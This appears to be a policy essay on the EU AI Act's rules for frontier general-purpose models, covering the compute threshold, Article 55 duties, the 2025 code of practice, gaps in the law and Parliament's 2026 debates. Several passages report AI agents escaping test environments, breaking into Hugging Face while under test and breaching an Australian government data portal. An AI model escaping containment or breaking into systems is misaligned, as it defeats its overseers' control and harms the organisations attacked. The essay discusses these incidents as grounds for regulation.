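A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations per second would need over 300 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, while 10,000 such chips would need less than twelve days. Lawmakers chose to measure training computation because a company knows it in advance. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Measuring a model's capabilities takes longer, and it is harder to agree on the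 results. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces recital 111, where lawmakers acknowledge that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only once it is on the market.

The computing threshold is a crude guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a later model below the threshold can be more capable than an earlier one above it. Under the law, the Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it is an exception.

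Article 55 gives developers of these models four further duties:

1. They must evaluate the model by the standards of the day, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.
3. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

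The law defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. If a model tries to escape a test environment and a monitor stops it, the attempt probably does not count, although regulators could learn as much from it as from a successful attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

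### The code of practice

The three governments got a code, but not the one they had asked for. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, until an official standard exists, developers of models with systemic risk may use an approved code to show that they comply. Developers who do not follow the code have the same duties and must prove compliance in some other way, which the Commission then assesses.

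Independent experts wrote the code of practice, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter goes well beyond the wording of Article 55. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and may develop or release a model only if its risk stays below that level. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for less urgent harm, with five days for a serious security breach such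 as the escape or theft of a model.

The party families had little to do with this chapter. One of the experts in charge was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had been warning about loss of control since 2023. When former negotiators of the AI Act, including Benifei, intervened in March 2025, they complained that a draft had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which had always been their groups' main concern.

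### Where recital 110 came from

Recital 110 is the clearest statement on frontier safety in the law itself. It explains what systemic risk means and lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", easier access to weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes major accidents, disinformation and discrimination.

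The recital's list of concerns resembles Delvaux's lost warning of seven years earlier, in more precise language, but the negotiators copied its wording from international texts that diplomats had agreed on a few weeks before the last trilogue. Parliament's text of June 2023 contains no such list, and the recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches". The phrase on control comes from the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Most of the rest follows, nearly word for word, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 countries had published two days earlier.

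The party families can take a little indirect credit, since twelve of their members had asked for a summit of this kind. The recital matters more than most because Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks, and the recital describes, for them and the Commission, what those include. It also gave the code a basis for making loss of control one of its four compulsory subjects.

### What the Act left out

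Five measures often come up in debates on frontier safety, and the AI Act does not contain any of them in full.

| Measure | What the final law has instead | Did a group propose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release a model | Notification, without approval | Not for models |
| Compulsory independent tests before release | The company's own tests | A weaker version, which Parliament lost |
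| Limit on computing power | A threshold that triggers duties | No |
| Power to halt training | Power to restrict or withdraw a model on the market | No |
| Cover for models kept in-house | Mostly exempt | Parliament's wording may have covered some |

"No" means that the measure does not appear in the April letter, Parliament's text or the groups' published positions on the bill. An individual member may still have raised it in a closed meeting.

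Bellamy's idea of marketing authorisation and the agency that five social democrats wanted in 2021 would have required public authorities to approve products and sensitive uses. Nobody extended this to the models themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman told US senators in May 2023 that he favoured licences for the most powerful models, five days after Parliament's committees had voted for a text that included no such licences.

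Parliament came closest on independent tests. Its Article 28b mentions independent experts twice, but both times only as an example of an appropriate method, after the words "such as". The final law is weaker still, with recital 114 referring to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The 2025 code restored part of what Parliament had asked for by requiring signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, normally with exceptions only if they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

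The Commission learns of a large model early and can eventually take it off the European market, but the law does not let it order a company to stop a training run. Under the code, the company undertakes to stop if its own measurements show that the risk has become unacceptable.

In-house models are the most important gap in the AI Act at the end of 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under Recital 97, the duties also do not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its public chatbot may already be outside that exemption. Article 55 covers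 risks from the development of models that a company intends to sell, but a powerful model that it keeps for its own research is mostly exempt.

Parliament's version applied before a developer made a model available or put it into service, and the bill's definition of putting a system into service included supplying it for the maker's own use in the EU. This might have covered some internal models, but it would have done little about a laboratory in California. No group seems to have treated the "putting into service" wording as a safeguard worth defending.

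### Four explanations

Timing explains much of why the AI Act lacks stronger frontier safety measures. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators had about five months to add rules for a technology that few of them had followed, and they had to finish before the June 2024 election. This explanation is weaker after 2024. The AI Omnibus reopened the law in 2026, but members fought over dates, machinery and nudifier apps. The bill was meant to lighten rules, so it was a poor place to add any, and the groups most open to regulation opposed reopening the law. In October 2026 the S&D Group still promised to "firmly oppose any attempt to re-open the AI Act", a position that also rules out adding the missing measures to it.

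The product-safety design best explains the last two gaps, because a law about goods on a market barely covers a company's laboratory or a model that nobody sells. The design explains the lack of independent testing less well, since EU product law often requires such testing. A pacemaker manufacturer needs a certificate from an outside body before selling its devices, and a new medicine needs a licence. Lawmakers could have adapted either scheme for the largest models.

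Distrust of talk about extinction clearly affected the members in April 2023, when they distanced themselves from the "alarmist" parts of the pause letter. That distrust faded faster than positions changed. Von der Leyen, from the EPP, quoted a warning about the risk of extinction from AI in her speech to Parliament in September 2023, during the trilogues. No group responded by asking for more than Article 28b.

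Industry pressure explains why the three governments attacked the rules that Parliament had written, and probably why most of those rules now apply to only a few models. It cannot explain why the political groups never asked for licences or limits on computing power, since lobbyists had no such proposals to defeat. Timing and distrust explain the absence of those measures better, while pressure from the governments probably mattered more for independent testing.

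### The families in late 2026

The incidents of 2026 led Parliament to debate several of the missing measures. In the plenary debate of 22 October, the S&D Group cited a June case in which an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal. Lagodinsky referred to reports of agents escaping their test environments. But much of the argument was about who should write the rules, and whether they should be written in Europe or worldwide.

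Voss, an EPP member who had called superintelligence hypothetical in 2021, now called for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Soares reports that he wanted liability, a duty to notify incidents, and compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market. Neither Parliament's text nor the final law had made such testing compulsory.

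Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, so AI inspectors would probably need to monitor the large stocks of chips used to train and run models, as well as companies' internal tests. Testing before market entry would also miss a break-in by a model still under evaluation. Voss's proposal is the most concrete from any of the party families, but it would need to cover both chips and internal tests to deal with the incidents that prompted the debate.

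Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" similar to arms control treaties. It would build on the Hiroshima Process by making its rules binding, and would include the United States and China. Such a treaty would go further than inspection, because states would agree not to build certain things, but he did not say in the debate what they would give up. Alex Agius Saliba of the S&D wanted a global forum with the same two countries. The Greens and social democrats also rejected self-regulation. Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to warnings by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that von der Leyen had echoed in her State of the Union speech.

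Arba Kokalari, Voss's colleague in the EPP, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules. She is right that this would give Europe more bargaining power, because the companies whose models cause the most concern are mostly in the United States and China, and European inspectors would need those governments' consent to inspect them. But the EU can already set conditions for any company that sells there, whether or not it has a leading developer of its own. Her argument is therefore stronger against Lagodinsky's treaty than against stricter European testing.

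The liberals again disagreed. Michael McNamara, who had negotiated the AI Omnibus for Renew, told the plenary that Europe had to talk to people it disagreed with, "and that means talking to China". Three weeks later, Renew published *Beating AI defeatism* (2026). In it, João Cotrim de Figueiredo, a Portuguese member, said Europe had 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 78% for America and 11% for China. He called for massive investment and simpler laws, and concluded, "We cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder." His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis asked for changes to data protection law to help researchers.

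Neither man mentioned the safety of the most capable models, perhaps more because of the occasion than because of their views, but they and McNamara plainly had different priorities. The group also complained that state aid rules had stopped two companies from using the publicly funded machine to train a model that might have rivalled an American one. More computing power would give Europe more influence over any treaty and more developers subject to it.

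On 12 November Parliament asked for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies with global security and societal implications, with the EU in a leading role. It passed the resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The rapporteur, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP, had started work before the summer's incidents. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) shows that members were already due to discuss a possible international convention on AI with national parliaments in April.

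The vote is the strongest formal support Parliament has given to controlling the most dangerous AI, but members could have voted for the resolution for other reasons. It is an own-initiative text, mainly about the use of AI in EU institutions and elections. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) lists its other requests, which include new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a reform of electoral law and an "AI observatory" to help Parliament's committees.

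Members also said that safeguards should not unnecessarily hamper innovation, and that the EU should scale up "European technology" and become independent in every part of the AI supply chain. The nuclear treaty they took as their model lets five states keep their weapons, while the others promise never to acquire them. Europe trains few of the most capable models, so under a similar AI agreement it could be among the states that promise not to develop them.
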